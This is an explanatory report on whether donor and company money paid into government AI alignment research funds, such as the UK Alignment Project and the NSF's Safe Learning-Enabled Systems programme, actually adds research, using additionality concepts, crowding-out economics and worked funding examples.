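# Does philanthropic money added to government alignment funding produce extra research?

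## What it means for a contribution to be additional

AI alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems do what their developers and users intend and stay under human oversight. Universities, non-profit groups and AI companies do this research, and governments have begun to fund some of it, sometimes jointly with private funders. The UK AI Security Institute, a research body in the British government's science and technology department, launched one such joint fund, the Alignment Project, in July 2025. The US National Science Foundation's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme also combined public and private money.

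The Alignment Project opened with a little over £15 million. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* announced the first grants, a group of new backers and another £12 million, bringing the total to £27 million. The UK government's press release from the same week, *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*, gives an amount for only one private backer, £5.6 million from OpenAI, and lists the other backers together.

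The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* describes those backers as government, industry and philanthropic funders. Schmidt Sciences is a philanthropic funder; OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Amazon Web Services are companies that build or sell AI; and the Canadian and Australian AI safety institutes spend other countries' public money. All of this money comes from outside the British institute, but the funders had different alternative uses for it. A foundation that already cares about AI safety might have given the same sum to another alignment group, while a company might have spent it on its own staff or products.

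OpenAI gave £5.6 million of the £27 million fund, but it added about a fifth of the research only if nobody would have behaved differently without the gift. That means the government would have left the gap unfilled, the other backers would have paid the same amounts, and OpenAI would have spent none of the money on alignment research elsewhere. The fund's total doesn't show whether any of this is true.

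### Spending, results and behaviour

The UK government's *The Green Book* (2026), the guidance that British departments must follow when they propose significant public spending, uses "additionality" for outcomes that result from an intervention and "deadweight" for outcomes that would have happened without it. Both are measured against "business as usual", which is what officials expect to happen if current arrangements continue.

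Business as usual includes whatever people and organisations would do to pursue their aims without the new measure, and whatever public bodies would do with their existing budgets. For a gift to a government fund, the benchmark is therefore what officials would do if they knew the gift was not coming and what the donor would do with the money instead, rather than simply the same fund minus the gift. The guidance also warns that overestimating the costs and risks of business as usual makes government action look unduly attractive. Anyone announcing a joint fund faces a similar temptation to exaggerate what would go wrong without it.

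People who evaluate innovation policy, mostly subsidies to firms, distinguish three kinds of additionality. Gök, in *Evaluation of Behavioural Additionality of Innovation Policy*, describes them as follows:

- Input additionality is the extra amount that a firm spends on research and development because of government support.
- Output additionality is the extra results that the firm produces because of that support.
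- Behavioural additionality is the difference that the support makes to how the firm acts.

The last of these dates from 1995. The researchers who introduced it complained that evaluators treated the firm as a black box, with money going in and products coming out, and learned little about what a policy had done inside it. The idea caught on, but without an agreed meaning. Gök finds at least four meanings in the scholarly literature, ranging from an extension of input additionality to a change in the firm's general conduct. A set of 33 official evaluations also contains at least four, which only partly match the scholarly ones.

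A contribution to an alignment fund is additional in inputs if it raises total spending on alignment research, and in outputs if it leads to more findings, methods or proofs. It is additional in behaviour if it changes what researchers or funders do. For example, an economist who had never worked on AI could take up an alignment problem and stay with it after the grant ran out. This is a realistic possibility, since the first grantees of the Alignment Project include the economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT. Behaviour would also change if a government began to pay for different research because a donor had asked it to.

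Funding can be additional in one sense but not another. *R&D and innovation policy in the Western Balkans* compared supported small and medium-sized firms in six countries with similar unsupported ones. It found behavioural additionality but no input or output additionality. A claim that a grant "was additional" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the kind of additionality.

It can also be unclear whose money is being tested. The UK AI Security Institute runs a separate scheme, the Challenge Fund, which asks applicants for "research that would not otherwise occur without this funding", according to the Institute's *Grants* page. The Alignment Project has no such criterion among the five listed in the Institute's *How to apply*, which cover relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the team's ability to deliver. The Challenge Fund's criterion is useful, but it only tests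 whether a project depends on its grant. Even if every project in a joint fund depended on its grant, a particular donor's money could still have added nothing, because the government would have paid for the same grants by itself.

### An accounting formula

The possible responses fit into one line of arithmetic:

**research added per pound = c × (1 − d − g + e)**

The letters stand for these quantities:

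- **d** is the share of the gift that the donor would have given to alignment research anyway, through this fund or by any other route.
- **g** is the fall in public money for alignment research per pound given. It is negative if public money rises.
- **e** is the extra that other funders give to alignment research because of the gift, again per pound. It is negative if the gift puts them off.
- **c** is the share of extra spending that becomes extra research, the remainder going on higher prices for the same researchers and computers.

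The formula compares a donor giving one pound with what would have happened otherwise. Without the gift, the donor would still have spent d on alignment research, the government would have spent g more, and other funders would have spent e less. The gift therefore changes total spending on alignment research by 1 − d − g + e, and multiplying by c converts this into the change in research.

In this example with invented values, a donor gives £10 million to a government alignment fund. Half the gift, £5 million, would have gone to alignment research anyway (d = 0.5). The government spends £2 million less than it would have (g = 0.2), and other donors spend £1 million more (e = 0.1). Spending on alignment research therefore rises by £4 million. Of this, £2.8 million buys research that would not otherwise exist (c = 0.7), and £1.2 million goes on higher prices. Each pound given buys 0.7 × 0.4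 = £0.28 of extra research.

None of the four numbers is an estimate. They serve to show how far the answer moves when one of them changes and the others stay put:

| Change to the example | Extra spending per pound | Research added by £10m |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.4 | £2.8m |
| d falls from 0.5 to 0 | 0.9 | £6.3m |
| d rises from 0.5 to 0.9 | 0 | nil |
| g falls from 0.2 to 0 | 0.6 | £4.2m |
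| g falls from 0.2 to −0.5 (public money rises) | 1.1 | £7.7m |
| g rises from 0.2 to 1 | −0.4 | a loss of £2.8m |
| e falls from 0.1 to 0 | 0.3 | £2.1m |
| e rises from 0.1 to 0.5 | 0.8 | £5.6m |
| c rises from 0.7 to 1 | 0.4 | £4.0m |
| c falls from 0.7 to 0.3 | 0.4 | £1.2m |

If the government withdraws a pound for every pound it receives from a donor, the fund is no bigger than before. If half the donor's gift would otherwise have gone to other alignment work, the field's total funding falls by that half. The donor would have done more for the field by continuing to fund its old grantees.

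The terms d, g and e carry equal weight. In this example, changing any of them by 0.1 changes the result by £0.7 million, so it is no use establishing that the government did not cut its budget while guessing what the donor would otherwise have done. Unlike them, the price term, c, cannot turn a gain into a loss, though it can shrink one almost to nothing.

Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund* reports the company as saying that its money would not influence the selection process and would increase the number of vetted projects the fund could support. This is roughly a claim that g is zero inside the fund. It is plausible enough, because the UK AI Security Institute received more than 800 applications, shortlisted 101 and funded 60, which left proposals that extra money could support. The claim does not constrain d, however. OpenAI also said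 that it would continue its own safety work, which makes it less likely that the gift replaced work inside the company, but the $7.5 million might otherwise have gone to other outside researchers.

Foreign public money raises the same question. CIFAR, the Canadian research organisation through which Canada's AI Safety Institute pays its share, describes a contribution of up to $1 million specifically for Canadian research in the field. If a purely Canadian programme would have paid for that research, d is high for the Canadian money, even if the joint fund is a useful way to choose projects.

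As for c, the price of research matters because people who can do it may be scarce. The UK government's Green Book makes a related point about loans to businesses. A firm kept open by a public loan employs workers whom other, perhaps more productive, firms might have hired, and the guidance counts this against the loan. Similarly, a new alignment grant might hire someone who was already doing alignment research elsewhere. If nobody replaces that person, the grant raises a salary but adds little research. If the money instead brings in a mathematician from another subject, most of it becomes new alignment research, although the formula ignores the loss to the other subject.

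The formula also ignores the quality of research, so a brilliant project and a pointless one of the same size count equally. It needs a stated time period as well, because a government might hold its budget steady in the year of a gift and cut it two years later. The value of g would then depend on when it was measured.

### Leverage ratios

Funders often describe joint programmes by their leverage ratio, which is usually the partners' money divided by the funder's own. If a government pays £10 million into a fund and its partners pay £17 million, the government can report a ratio of 1.7, or "£1.70 for every pound of public money". This ratio is not evidence that the government caused anything unless we also know what the partners would have done otherwise. If they would have spent the same £17 million on alignment research through their own programmes, the ratio would still be 1.7, but the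 government's money would have attracted no extra funding.

Donors can also report a high matching ratio without increasing alignment spending. Suppose a ministry has set aside £10 million for alignment grants. A donor offers £1 million, and the ministry reduces its own share to £9 million. The donor can now report £9 of public money for every £1 it gave. But g is 1, so even if the donor would otherwise have spent its money on opera (d = 0), the extra alignment spending is 1 − 0 − 1 + 0, which is zero. The donation takes £1 million from opera and frees the same amount for the ministry to spend on something else.

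Conversely, if a donor pays for a project alone, with money that would never have gone to alignment research, the leverage ratio is zero but every pound is extra spending. There is no reason to expect leverage and extra spending to rise and fall together. When each partner in a joint fund counts the others' money as its own leverage, the claims can also add up to more than the fund contains, which raises the question of how to divide the credit.

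GiveWell, a US organisation that researches and recommends charities, uses "leverage" in *Revisiting leverage* (2018) to mean influence on how other funders allocate their money. Unlike the ratio, leverage in this sense is causal. The opposite effect, in which spending on a programme crowds out money that would otherwise have come from elsewhere, is called "funging", from "fungibility".

The post works through the cost per life saved in an imaginary case. A charity spends $5,000 on magic pills, and this is certain to make the government spend another $5,000 on distributing them. The pills save 1,000 lives. Without them, the government would have used its $5,000 to save 250 lives.

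- One method counts everybody's costs. The total is $10,000 for 1,000 lives, or $10 per life. GiveWell used this method in 2011.
- Another discounts the government's costs by half, because its money would otherwise have done half as much good. The total is $7,500, or $7.50 per life. GiveWell used this one from 2014 to 2016.
- The method that GiveWell had adopted by 2018 counts only the charity's $5,000 as a cost, and subtracts the 250 lives that the government would have saved anyway. This gives 750 lives for $5,000, or about $6.67 per life.

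Only the last of the three methods compares the world with the charity's spending to the world without it, and it is the right model for a joint research fund. In this method, GiveWell also tries to value what public money funds when it is moved elsewhere. The formula above gives no value to public money that leaves alignment research, because the question here is about alignment research only. A donor who also cares about public health might not mind if a ministry moved £2 million from alignment grants to hospitals.

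GiveWell's adjustments made the Schistosomiasis Control Initiative, which supports deworming programmes, look twice as cost-effective as it did when all costs were counted equally. Governments and drug companies covered about 60% of the costs of those programmes, and GiveWell expected that most of these resources would otherwise have gone to less valuable uses. The adjustments reduced the estimated cost-effectiveness of the Against Malaria Foundation, which pays for bednets, to 0.8 times its unadjusted value. Other funders had paid for some of the distributions that the foundation considered but did not fund, which suggested that they would also have paid for some of those it did fund.

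GiveWell acknowledges that these numbers rest on more guesswork than most of its analysis. Its best guesses were that a marginal bednet distribution had about a 40% chance of going unfunded without the foundation, and that a marginal programme of seasonal malaria medicine had about a 70% chance of going unfunded without the charity that backs it. Its model also left out the possibility that a charity demonstrates a new programme which governments later take over. GiveWell could at least look at what had happened to bednet distributions that the foundation turned down, whereas a newly created alignment fund has no such record to check.

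### What a matching offer promises

In co-funding, several funders pay into one programme, with no rule tying one payment to another. In matching, one funder pays only if another does, and in proportion to what the other pays. The matching funder's promise to keep its money otherwise would show what happens without the other payment, if the promise were reliable. GiveWell doubted such promises as early as 2011, in *Why you shouldn’t let “donation matching” affect your giving*. It explained that it could easily have offered its readers a match, because some donors planning six-figure gifts would have agreed to call them one, but it declined because those donors were going to give anyway.

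GiveWell calls this illusory matching and guessed that it is the norm. It also describes two genuine kinds. In coordination matching, a large funder wants a specific project to happen but will pay part of the cost only if others supply the rest, as when someone offers $100,000 on condition that a charity finds the other $900,000. GiveWell guessed that this was by far the least common kind. In influence matching, the funder really would withhold the money, and uses the condition to steer other people's giving towards a charity of the funder's choice. The second donor's dollar then does bring in another dollar. GiveWell objects that the second donor may have passed over a better charity to get the match, and has rewarded the first donor for making an unconditional gift conditional.

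Real offers often fall between these types. *The counterfactual validity of donation matching* arranges them on a scale. At one end, the matching funder cancels out the other donor's contribution. Further along, the funder ignores it, or responds with money that would otherwise have gone to something about as valuable. At the far end, the match uses money that would otherwise have gone to something much less valuable. The scale is useful for thinking about d, which need not be 0 or 1. For example, a foundation might offer to match a ministry's spending on alignment research when it would otherwise give 80% of the money directly to alignment groups. This is a true conditional offer to the ministry, but it adds only 20p in the pound to alignment spending before anyone else responds.

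GiveWell itself later took up matching campaigns, while repeating that a promise to "double your impact" is true only if the matching donor would not otherwise have given to the charity. A critic replied in *GiveWell donation matching* that donors did not realise how much less rigorously GiveWell vetted matches than charities. The vetting probably could not be equally rigorous, because an outsider can inspect records of a charity's work but must rely largely on the matching donor to learn what would otherwise have happened to the money. A donor who wants the match to succeed has a reason to say that the charity would not otherwise have received it.

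## How outside money enters government alignment programmes

The UK AI Security Institute and the US National Science Foundation (NSF) both took outside money for alignment research, but neither publicly tied its own spending to what its partners paid. Whether the outside money added anything depended instead on factors such as who held it and how easily officials could use it in place of government money.

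### Who paid into the Alignment Project

British ministers launched the Alignment Project on 30 July 2025 with nine backers besides the AI Security Institute. The UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development* put its funding at "over £15 million". The Government of Canada (2025) gave a more exact total of £15.9 million (C$29 million). Six more backers joined in February 2026, when the fund grew by £12 million.

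The table sorts the backers by kind. A dash means that neither the Institute nor the British government gave an amount when announcing the fund.

| Kind of backer | Name | Joined | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| British public | UK AI Security Institute | July 2025 | – |
| British public | UK Research and Innovation | July 2025 | – |
| British public | Advanced Research and Invention Agency | July 2025 | – |
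| Foreign public | Canadian AI Safety Institute, through CIFAR | July 2025 | up to C$1m in cash (about £550,000) |
| Foreign public | Australian AI Safety Institute | February 2026 | – |
| Company | Amazon Web Services | July 2025 | up to £5m in computing credits |
| Company | Anthropic | July 2025 | – |
| Company | OpenAI | February 2026 | £5.6m in cash |
| Company | Microsoft | February 2026 | – |
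| Philanthropic | Schmidt Sciences | July 2025 | – |
| Philanthropic | Renaissance Philanthropy | February 2026 | – |
| Philanthropic or venture | Halcyon Futures, Safe AI Fund | July 2025 | – |
| Philanthropic or venture | AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, Sympatico Ventures | February 2026 | – |

The "philanthropic or venture" label is vague because the UK AI Security Institute lists venture capital as a type of backer but does not say which backers invest and which donate. The difference matters because investors expect to get their money back.

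Only three contributions have a stated amount. The two in cash, from OpenAI and Canada, total about £6.15 million, less than a quarter of the £27 million fund. The most important missing number is the Institute's own contribution. Without it, an outsider cannot calculate the fund's leverage ratio or begin to assess whether the Institute spent less than it would have alone.

Some of the £12 million added in February may also be British public money. OpenAI's share was £5.6 million. The UK AI Security Institute credited its partners collectively with bringing the total to £27 million, and those partners include British public bodies, which may have provided some of the remaining £6.4 million.

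It is also unclear how much of the launch total was cash. Davidson (2025), in *Calls open for global AI alignment research initiative*, listed the Amazon Web Services credits as "in addition" to the fund's £15 million. The Canadian government, however, described the £15.9 million as an investment from a coalition that included Amazon Web Services, and credits are the only contribution the company mentioned at the launch. If the total included the credits, nearly a third of it could have been computing time, leaving about £11 million for everything else. Anthropic also supplied computing resources, according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*, which makes the cash share even harder to determine.

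UK Research and Innovation, the country's main public research funder, and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, which backs high-risk research, are hard to classify because their money is British public money but does not come from the Institute. If either body moved money into the fund from other alignment grants, that money did not increase British public spending on alignment research. At the launch, Charlotte Deane, who heads one of UK Research and Innovation's councils, spoke of "coordinating our efforts" with the Institute. That sounds more like coordinating existing plans than adding new money, though it is only a phrase in a press release.

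### From application to grant

The Institute set out its rules for applicants in the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* and in the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025), a list of answers that officials extended after a webinar in August. Selection ran in five steps:

1. Applicants sent a short expression of interest through the science department's online portal by 10 September 2025. They had 500 words for the problem they wanted to solve, 500 for what they would deliver and when, and 200 for the budget. Universities, non-profit groups and companies in any country could apply.
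2. Officials checked eligibility and finances. The Institute's "research sponsors", experts whom it assigned to proposals, then judged the remaining applications against the fund's five criteria. Applications came from 466 institutions in 42 countries, and about one in eight made the shortlist.
3. Each shortlisted team spent three or four weeks with a research sponsor, who helped it improve its methods, plan and budget. The full proposal was due on 15 October.
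4. A panel of expert reviewers assessed the full proposals and made recommendations. The Institute kept the research sponsors off this panel so that nobody would be judging a proposal they had helped to write. Each funder could also review and score proposals by its own criteria.
5. A selection board made the final decisions. This is apparently the body that the Institute's February announcement calls a moderation board. Sixty of the 101 shortlisted projects got money.

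The successful teams' host organisations then signed a funding agreement. They would normally receive their money monthly in arrears, after reporting on milestones.

The five criteria do not test for additionality, but two smaller rules touch on it. The UK AI Security Institute asked applicants to explain in their 200-word budget summary why their organisation needed the money. The Institute's *The Alignment Project Cost Guidance* also rules out paying for activities that are "fully funded elsewhere". These rules should screen out research that already has a sponsor, but not research that another funder was about to sponsor, which is the harder case for additionality.

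The funding agreement also gives the Alignment Project a free, worldwide licence to use any intellectual property that a grantee develops. The Project can sub-license it, so company backers could in principle use what their money helps to produce. This gives AI companies a commercial reason to support outside research, so they might have paid for some of it anyway.

### One application form, several budgets

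The Institute's answers to applicants describe a looser arrangement than a single pot of money from which officials pay every grant. For example, only "certain funders" would consider companies, and a company might receive venture investment in exchange for shares instead of a grant. Rules on publishing results could vary with the source of the money. The funding agreement is between the host organisation and "the funder(s)".

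The recommended length was four to six months for projects that the Institute paid for directly, compared with six to 24 months for the Alignment Project in general. The Institute did not explain the difference in its answers. One possible reason is that British departments have annual budgets that end in March, and a four-month project starting in late November would finish around then. If so, private money could add to research by paying for longer projects that the Institute's own budget made difficult, even if the number of projects stayed the same.

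The £27 million is therefore better understood as the total that several backers agreed to spend on projects from a shared competition. This limits how far one backer's money can replace another's. OpenAI's money frees up Institute funds only where both could have paid for the same project. If the Institute would never have funded a particular start-up, a venture investor's stake in it doesn't free up any Institute funds.

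OpenAI's money probably arrived after the reviewers had done most of their work, which makes OpenAI's claim that it did not influence the selection easier to believe. The Institute had planned to notify applicants of its decisions by 19 November 2025, three months before OpenAI joined. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* also described the Institute as having a large pool of proposals that had already "undergone expert review".

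The Institute had announced the fund's original budget well before OpenAI's gift became public, so officials could not easily have cut it afterwards without anyone noticing. They could still have put less new money into the February expansion than they would have without OpenAI, and this would not show in any published figure.

### The American programme

The NSF, which funds much of the basic research in American universities, opened its Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme in February 2023 with two private partners. One was Open Philanthropy, a US grantmaker that renamed itself Coefficient Giving in late 2025. The other was Good Ventures, the foundation that supplied most of the money for the grants Open Philanthropy recommended.

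The National Science Foundation planned to spend $20 million through its 2023 call for proposals, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems*, split evenly between fiscal years 2023 and 2024. It expected to make about nine awards a year, with up to five smaller projects receiving at most $800,000 each and up to four larger ones receiving at most $1.5 million each. Nine awards would use the full $10 million annual budget only if every project asked for the maximum.

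Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $5 million to the NSF, which would "regrant the funds" to researchers. The NSF did not say in its call whether the programme's planned $20 million includes this grant. If it does, the private partners paid a quarter of the total and the NSF paid $15 million. If it doesn't, the programme had $25 million to spend.

The NSF ran the selection itself:

- A programme officer, usually with three to ten outside experts, reviewed each proposal. They applied the agency's two standard criteria, intellectual merit and benefit to society, along with four specific to the programme, such as whether the researchers had a plan for testing their safety claims.
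- The programme officer then recommended awards to a division director, and a grants officer made the legal commitment.
- Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures could observe the review, read the proposals, and see panel summaries and reviews without the reviewers' names. The NSF made the award decisions.
- The partners' employees could not take part in any proposal, even as unpaid collaborators. The partners would, however, receive information from the researchers' annual and final reports.

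Formally, a backer of the British fund had more say than an NSF partner, because it could score proposals by its own criteria. How much influence a funder gains from attending meetings without a vote is a separate question.

The first year's awards came to $10.9 million for 11 projects, according to the National Science Foundation's *NSF invests $10.9M in the development of safe artificial intelligence technologies*. This is slightly more than planned, but the difference can't be attributed to the donors, because agencies often adjust their totals after seeing the proposals and the NSF did not say how much of the $10.9 million was its own. For the second year, the $10 million in the call is only a plan. Finding the actual total requires adding up the individual awards, which should be recognisable because the NSF told applicants to begin their titles with "SLES".

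Some of this work was not alignment research in a narrow sense. A Harvard team's proposal to develop mathematical assurances that generative AI would not stray from its intended behaviour clearly qualifies. But a University of Virginia team proposed to stress-test software for self-driving cars, and a team led from Virginia Tech studied AI in power systems. These projects may well be valuable, but they mean that a dollar donated to the NSF's programme could add less than a dollar to alignment research.

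### Where the money sits, and what it can replace

Outside money reached the two programmes by four main routes, besides venture investment:

| Route | Who holds the money | Who chooses the projects | Could the lead agency spend less of its own? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gift to the agency (Open Philanthropy to the NSF) | The NSF | The NSF | Yes, on any award in the programme |
| Grant with an outside administrator (OpenAI, with Renaissance Philanthropy) | OpenAI does not say | The Alignment Project's existing process | Yes, on projects that OpenAI's money covers |
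| Credits in kind (Amazon Web Services) | The company, until researchers use them | The Alignment Project's process, with the company's part in allocating credits unclear | Yes, but only on computing |
| Parallel grants (Canada, through CIFAR) | CIFAR | CIFAR funds Canadian projects from the shared competition | Only if it would have funded the same Canadian projects |

A gift to the agency gives officials the most freedom. The NSF told researchers to acknowledge that their award was "supported in part" by funds from Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, so donated and public dollars could support the same project. If the $5 million was part of the $20 million, its effect depends on what the NSF would have spent without it, and the call for proposals doesn't show that. If the NSF would have spent $15 million, the gift added $5 million to the programme's budget. If it would have spent $20 million,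 the gift freed $5 million for other kinds of science and added nothing to the programme. If there would have been no programme without the partners, the gift brought in $15 million of public money.

It is less clear how OpenAI's money reaches researchers. The company says only that Renaissance Philanthropy, a non-profit that runs programmes for donors, "is supporting the grant's administration". This could mean that Renaissance Philanthropy holds the money and pays researchers, or that it only handles paperwork. If it brought in OpenAI's money and none of its own, that could explain why the Institute lists it as a backer without giving an amount.

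If an intermediary held OpenAI's money, the Institute could not spend it on something else. But the Institute could still divert its own money, which is more likely. If it had set aside £500,000 for a project and OpenAI's money then paid for that project, the Institute would have £500,000 to use as it liked. It could spend this on the next proposal down the list or on staff salaries, regardless of who held OpenAI's money.

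Computing credits can replace cash even though they can't be used to pay researchers, because the Institute's cost guidance allows grantees to claim for cloud computing. If a team would otherwise have requested £80,000 in cash for computing, free credits save the Alignment Project that amount. Credits replace cash up to the amount that grantees would have spent on computing anyway, and beyond that they enable experiments that would not otherwise have happened. The credits may have cost Amazon much less than their £5 million face value if the company had spare capacity. The offer is also for "up to" £5 million, so researchers may not use the full amount.

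Brooks (2026) reported in *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* that four Canadian projects would each receive C$165,000 for one year, with a possible second. The first year costs C$660,000. Extending all four would bring the total to C$1.32 million, so the promised C$1 million cannot cover a full second year for every project. CIFAR funds the four projects under its own research programme, bringing that programme to sixteen projects. Adding the programme's total to the Alignment Project's would therefore count these four grants twice.

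The British institute could save money only if it would otherwise have funded those four projects itself. The greater doubt is still whether a Canadian competition would have paid for them. Three of the four lead researchers already held Canada CIFAR AI Chairs, which CIFAR uses to support leading AI researchers, so CIFAR already knew them. But the British call may have prompted them to propose alignment work they would not otherwise have thought of.

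### What the law allows

US officials who receive money for the government must normally pay it into the Treasury, and an agency may not add to the budget Congress has given it unless a statute permits this. The National Science Foundation Act of 1950 allows the NSF to receive and use donated funds, provided that donors attach no restriction except that the money must further one or more of the agency's general purposes.

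This condition protects the agency more than the donor. On its face, it leaves a donor little room to make a gift legally conditional on the NSF keeping its own spending at a certain level. In practice, Open Philanthropy's protection was probably the public call for proposals, in which the NSF had committed itself to a named programme and an approximate budget. An agency that wants further gifts also has a reason to honour such commitments.

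In Britain, under the Treasury's handbook *Managing Public Money*, a department's outside income goes by default to the Consolidated Fund, the government's central account. The department may keep and spend it only with the Treasury's agreement and Parliament's authority. With that permission, the income offsets the department's spending, so a gift of £5.6 million lets it spend £5.6 million more within the same budget limit. But the department may move its own money from alignment research to another purpose at the same time, and the Treasury may set a lower limit the following year.

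These rules apply to money that passes through a department's accounts. If CIFAR pays a Canadian university directly, the British department receives no income, so it doesn't need permission to keep any. The same would be true of OpenAI's money if Renaissance Philanthropy paid researchers itself. This may make an outside administrator attractive to everyone involved, though OpenAI gives no reason for choosing one.

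### Co-funding without a match

Both programmes were set up as co-funding in their published terms. The British government invited other governments, philanthropists and companies to "come forward" with grants, computing or investment, and set no ratio between their contributions and its own. OpenAI described its grant as money to "co-fund" the project alongside other backers. The NSF made its $20 million "subject to the availability of funds", a standard caution, but one that means it did not promise its partners a minimum contribution in the call.

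Researchers did not have to find matching money either. The Alignment Project covers all of a project's eligible costs. The NSF prohibited applicants from even volunteering a contribution, which stopped rich universities from buying an advantage.

The funders may still have agreed conditions in private. For example, Open Philanthropy and the NSF might have informally agreed that the NSF would contribute three dollars for every dollar from Open Philanthropy. That would have made it harder for the NSF to reduce its share of Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, but it could still have found the money by cutting a different programme that funded similar research.

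## Whether governments spend less when donors pay

Neither the British institute nor the NSF publicly promised its partners that it would maintain its own spending. The public money that officials withdraw for each pound donated (g in the accounting formula) therefore depends on what they want and how freely they can move money. An economic theorem about funders in this position is discouraging for donors.

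### The neutrality result

Published alignment research is close to what economists call a public good, because everyone can use it, whoever paid for it. Suppose a ministry and a foundation each give £10 million a year to such research, and each cares only about the total amount of research and what it can do with the rest of its own money. Parliament then takes £1 million from the ministry and hands it to the foundation. The foundation now gives £11 million, the ministry gives £9 million, and the total stays at £20 million.

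Neither funder has a reason to act differently. The ministry is £1 million poorer, but the foundation gives £1 million more, so the ministry can afford the same combinations of research and other spending as before, and it chooses the same one. The foundation is £1 million richer, but the ministry gives £1 million less, so the foundation's options and choice are also unchanged. Peter Warr first proved this neutrality result in 1983. *On the private provision of public goods* (Bergstrom, Blume and Varian, 1986) extended it to a more general model, in which a small redistribution of wealth among contributors leaves the amount of the public good unchanged.

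The redistribution has to be small enough that the same funders go on contributing. A ministry that gives £1 million and loses £3 million can cut its contribution by at most £1 million. The funders also need to know a good deal about one another. Barbieri and Malueg show that when contributors have private information, crowding out can be one for one, less or more.

### A gift and a match

A donation to a government fund differs from this example because nobody takes the money from the government first. The gift makes the government slightly richer, so it will want to spend a little of the extra money on alignment.

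Suppose a government has a budget B and wants a share β of all available money to go to alignment research. A donor gives P to alignment without conditions, and the government adds G of its own.

1. The money available for all purposes is B + P.
2. The government wants the alignment total, G + P, to equal β(B + P).
3. Subtracting P from both sides gives **G = βB − (1 − β)P**.

With a budget of £1,500 million and a β of 1%, the government spends £15 million on alignment if there is no donor. If a donor gives £12 million, the government spends 15 − 0.99 × 12 = £3.12 million, so total spending on alignment rises only to £15.12 million. Although the government has obeyed every condition of the gift, the other £11.88 million has in effect paid for roads, hospitals or other things the government wanted.

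Now let the donor offer 80p for every pound that the government spends on alignment. The total is then 1.8G, and the government has B − G left for everything else. A government that always wants to divide its money in fixed shares behaves as if it were maximising

β × log(1.8G) + (1 − β) × log(B − G).

The 1.8 adds the same constant to every option, so it doesn't affect the choice. The best G is βB, or £15 million, the same as without a donor. The donor pays £12 million, as before, but the total is now £27 million.

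| Donor's offer | Government pays | Donor pays | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | £15m | nil | £15m |
| £12m without conditions | £3.12m | £12m | £15.12m |
| 80p per public pound | £15m | £12m | £27m |
| 80p per public pound, up to £6m | £9.06m | £6m | £15.06m |

The match discourages a government from withdrawing its own money because it loses £1.80 of research for every £1 it moves out of alignment, compared with £1 under the unconditional gift.

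The last row of the table shows how a cap can weaken a match. A government that spends £7.5 million has already earned the whole £6 million, and spending more earns it nothing further. It therefore treats the match like an unconditional gift. A capped match protects public spending only if the cap is high enough that the government would risk losing some of the donor's money by cutting its own spending.

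These numbers are similar to those for the Alignment Project's launch and expansion, but they are only illustrative, because the split between the Institute's money and other funders' money is unknown.

The answer also depends on two assumptions. The first is how readily the government will shift spending between alignment and other things. Matching makes alignment research cheaper for the government, which encourages it to buy more but also lets it reach its old total with less of its own money. These effects cancel exactly in the example because it assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1. This elasticity is the percentage change in the ratio of the two kinds of spending when their relative price changes by 1%. If it were 0.5, the government would cut its payment to about £11.2 million and the total would be £20.2 million. If it were 2, the government would pay about £26.8 million and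 the total would be £48.2 million.

The other assumption is the size of the budget. For an unconditional gift, g is 1 − β, so nearly all the money goes to other uses when officials can move it anywhere in a budget of £1,500 million. Suppose instead that an agency with only £30 million makes the decision, and that it wants to spend half of whatever it has on alignment. It also starts by spending £15 million on alignment. After a gift of £12 million, it cuts its own spending to £9 million, total alignment spending is £21 million, and g is 0.5 rather than 0.99. A donor should therefore ask who can move the money and across how large a budget.

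### What keeps public money in place

Real governments also set budgets in advance. A gift that arrives in February can't change what a department decided to spend the previous autumn, so g may be close to zero at first. This effect lasts only until the next budget, and it disappears if officials expect the gift. The NSF announced its programme and its private partners together, so it could have set its own share with the donors' $5 million in mind. OpenAI, by contrast, joined the Alignment Project more than six months after its launch.

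Donors often use earmarks to restrict a gift to a stated purpose, but the government can still withdraw its own money from that purpose. In the example, all of the £12 million went to alignment, as an earmark would require. Earmarks do make a difference when the gift is larger than anything the government would have spent on that purpose. Once the donor gives more than about £15.15 million, the government has no alignment money left to withdraw, so each further pound adds a full pound to alignment funding.

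A donor could try to reach this point with less money by choosing a narrow topic. If officials would have spent only £500,000 on a particular branch of mathematics, a gift of £3 million for that branch must raise spending on it by at least £2.5 million. But officials could still offset this increase by cutting a neighbouring branch of alignment research. The law on donations to the NSF also leaves little scope for narrow restrictions.

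The theorem also assumes that a government doesn't care who pays, but politicians like to take credit for spending. A minister who has announced £15 million of public money will be reluctant to explain why it has fallen to £3.12 million. This reluctance helps the donor only if people can see the government's own share, which they can't in the British case. The minister can announce £27 million however it is split, and so has no such reason to defend the public part.

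Finally, grant money tends to stay with the purpose it was given for, which economists call the flypaper effect. Batniji and Bendavid (2013), in *Considerations in Assessing the Evidence and Implications of Aid Displacement*, summarise research on grants from the US federal government to states and from states to local governments. Whatever the grant was for, recipients moved between 10 and 75 cents of each dollar to other uses and left the other 25 to 90 cents for the intended purpose, compared with only a penny in the pound in the example above.

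Institutional habit may explain part of this. When a donor gives money, a finance minister has little time to reopen a small research budget, and the official who runs the programme does not want to propose a cut. Such a wide range is strong evidence against exact neutrality, but it is little help in choosing a value for g.

### Universities and charities in the United States

Most research on crowding out examines whether public grants discourage private donors. In *Does the Government Free Ride?*, Becker and Lindsay (1994) instead examined whether private donations replace government spending.

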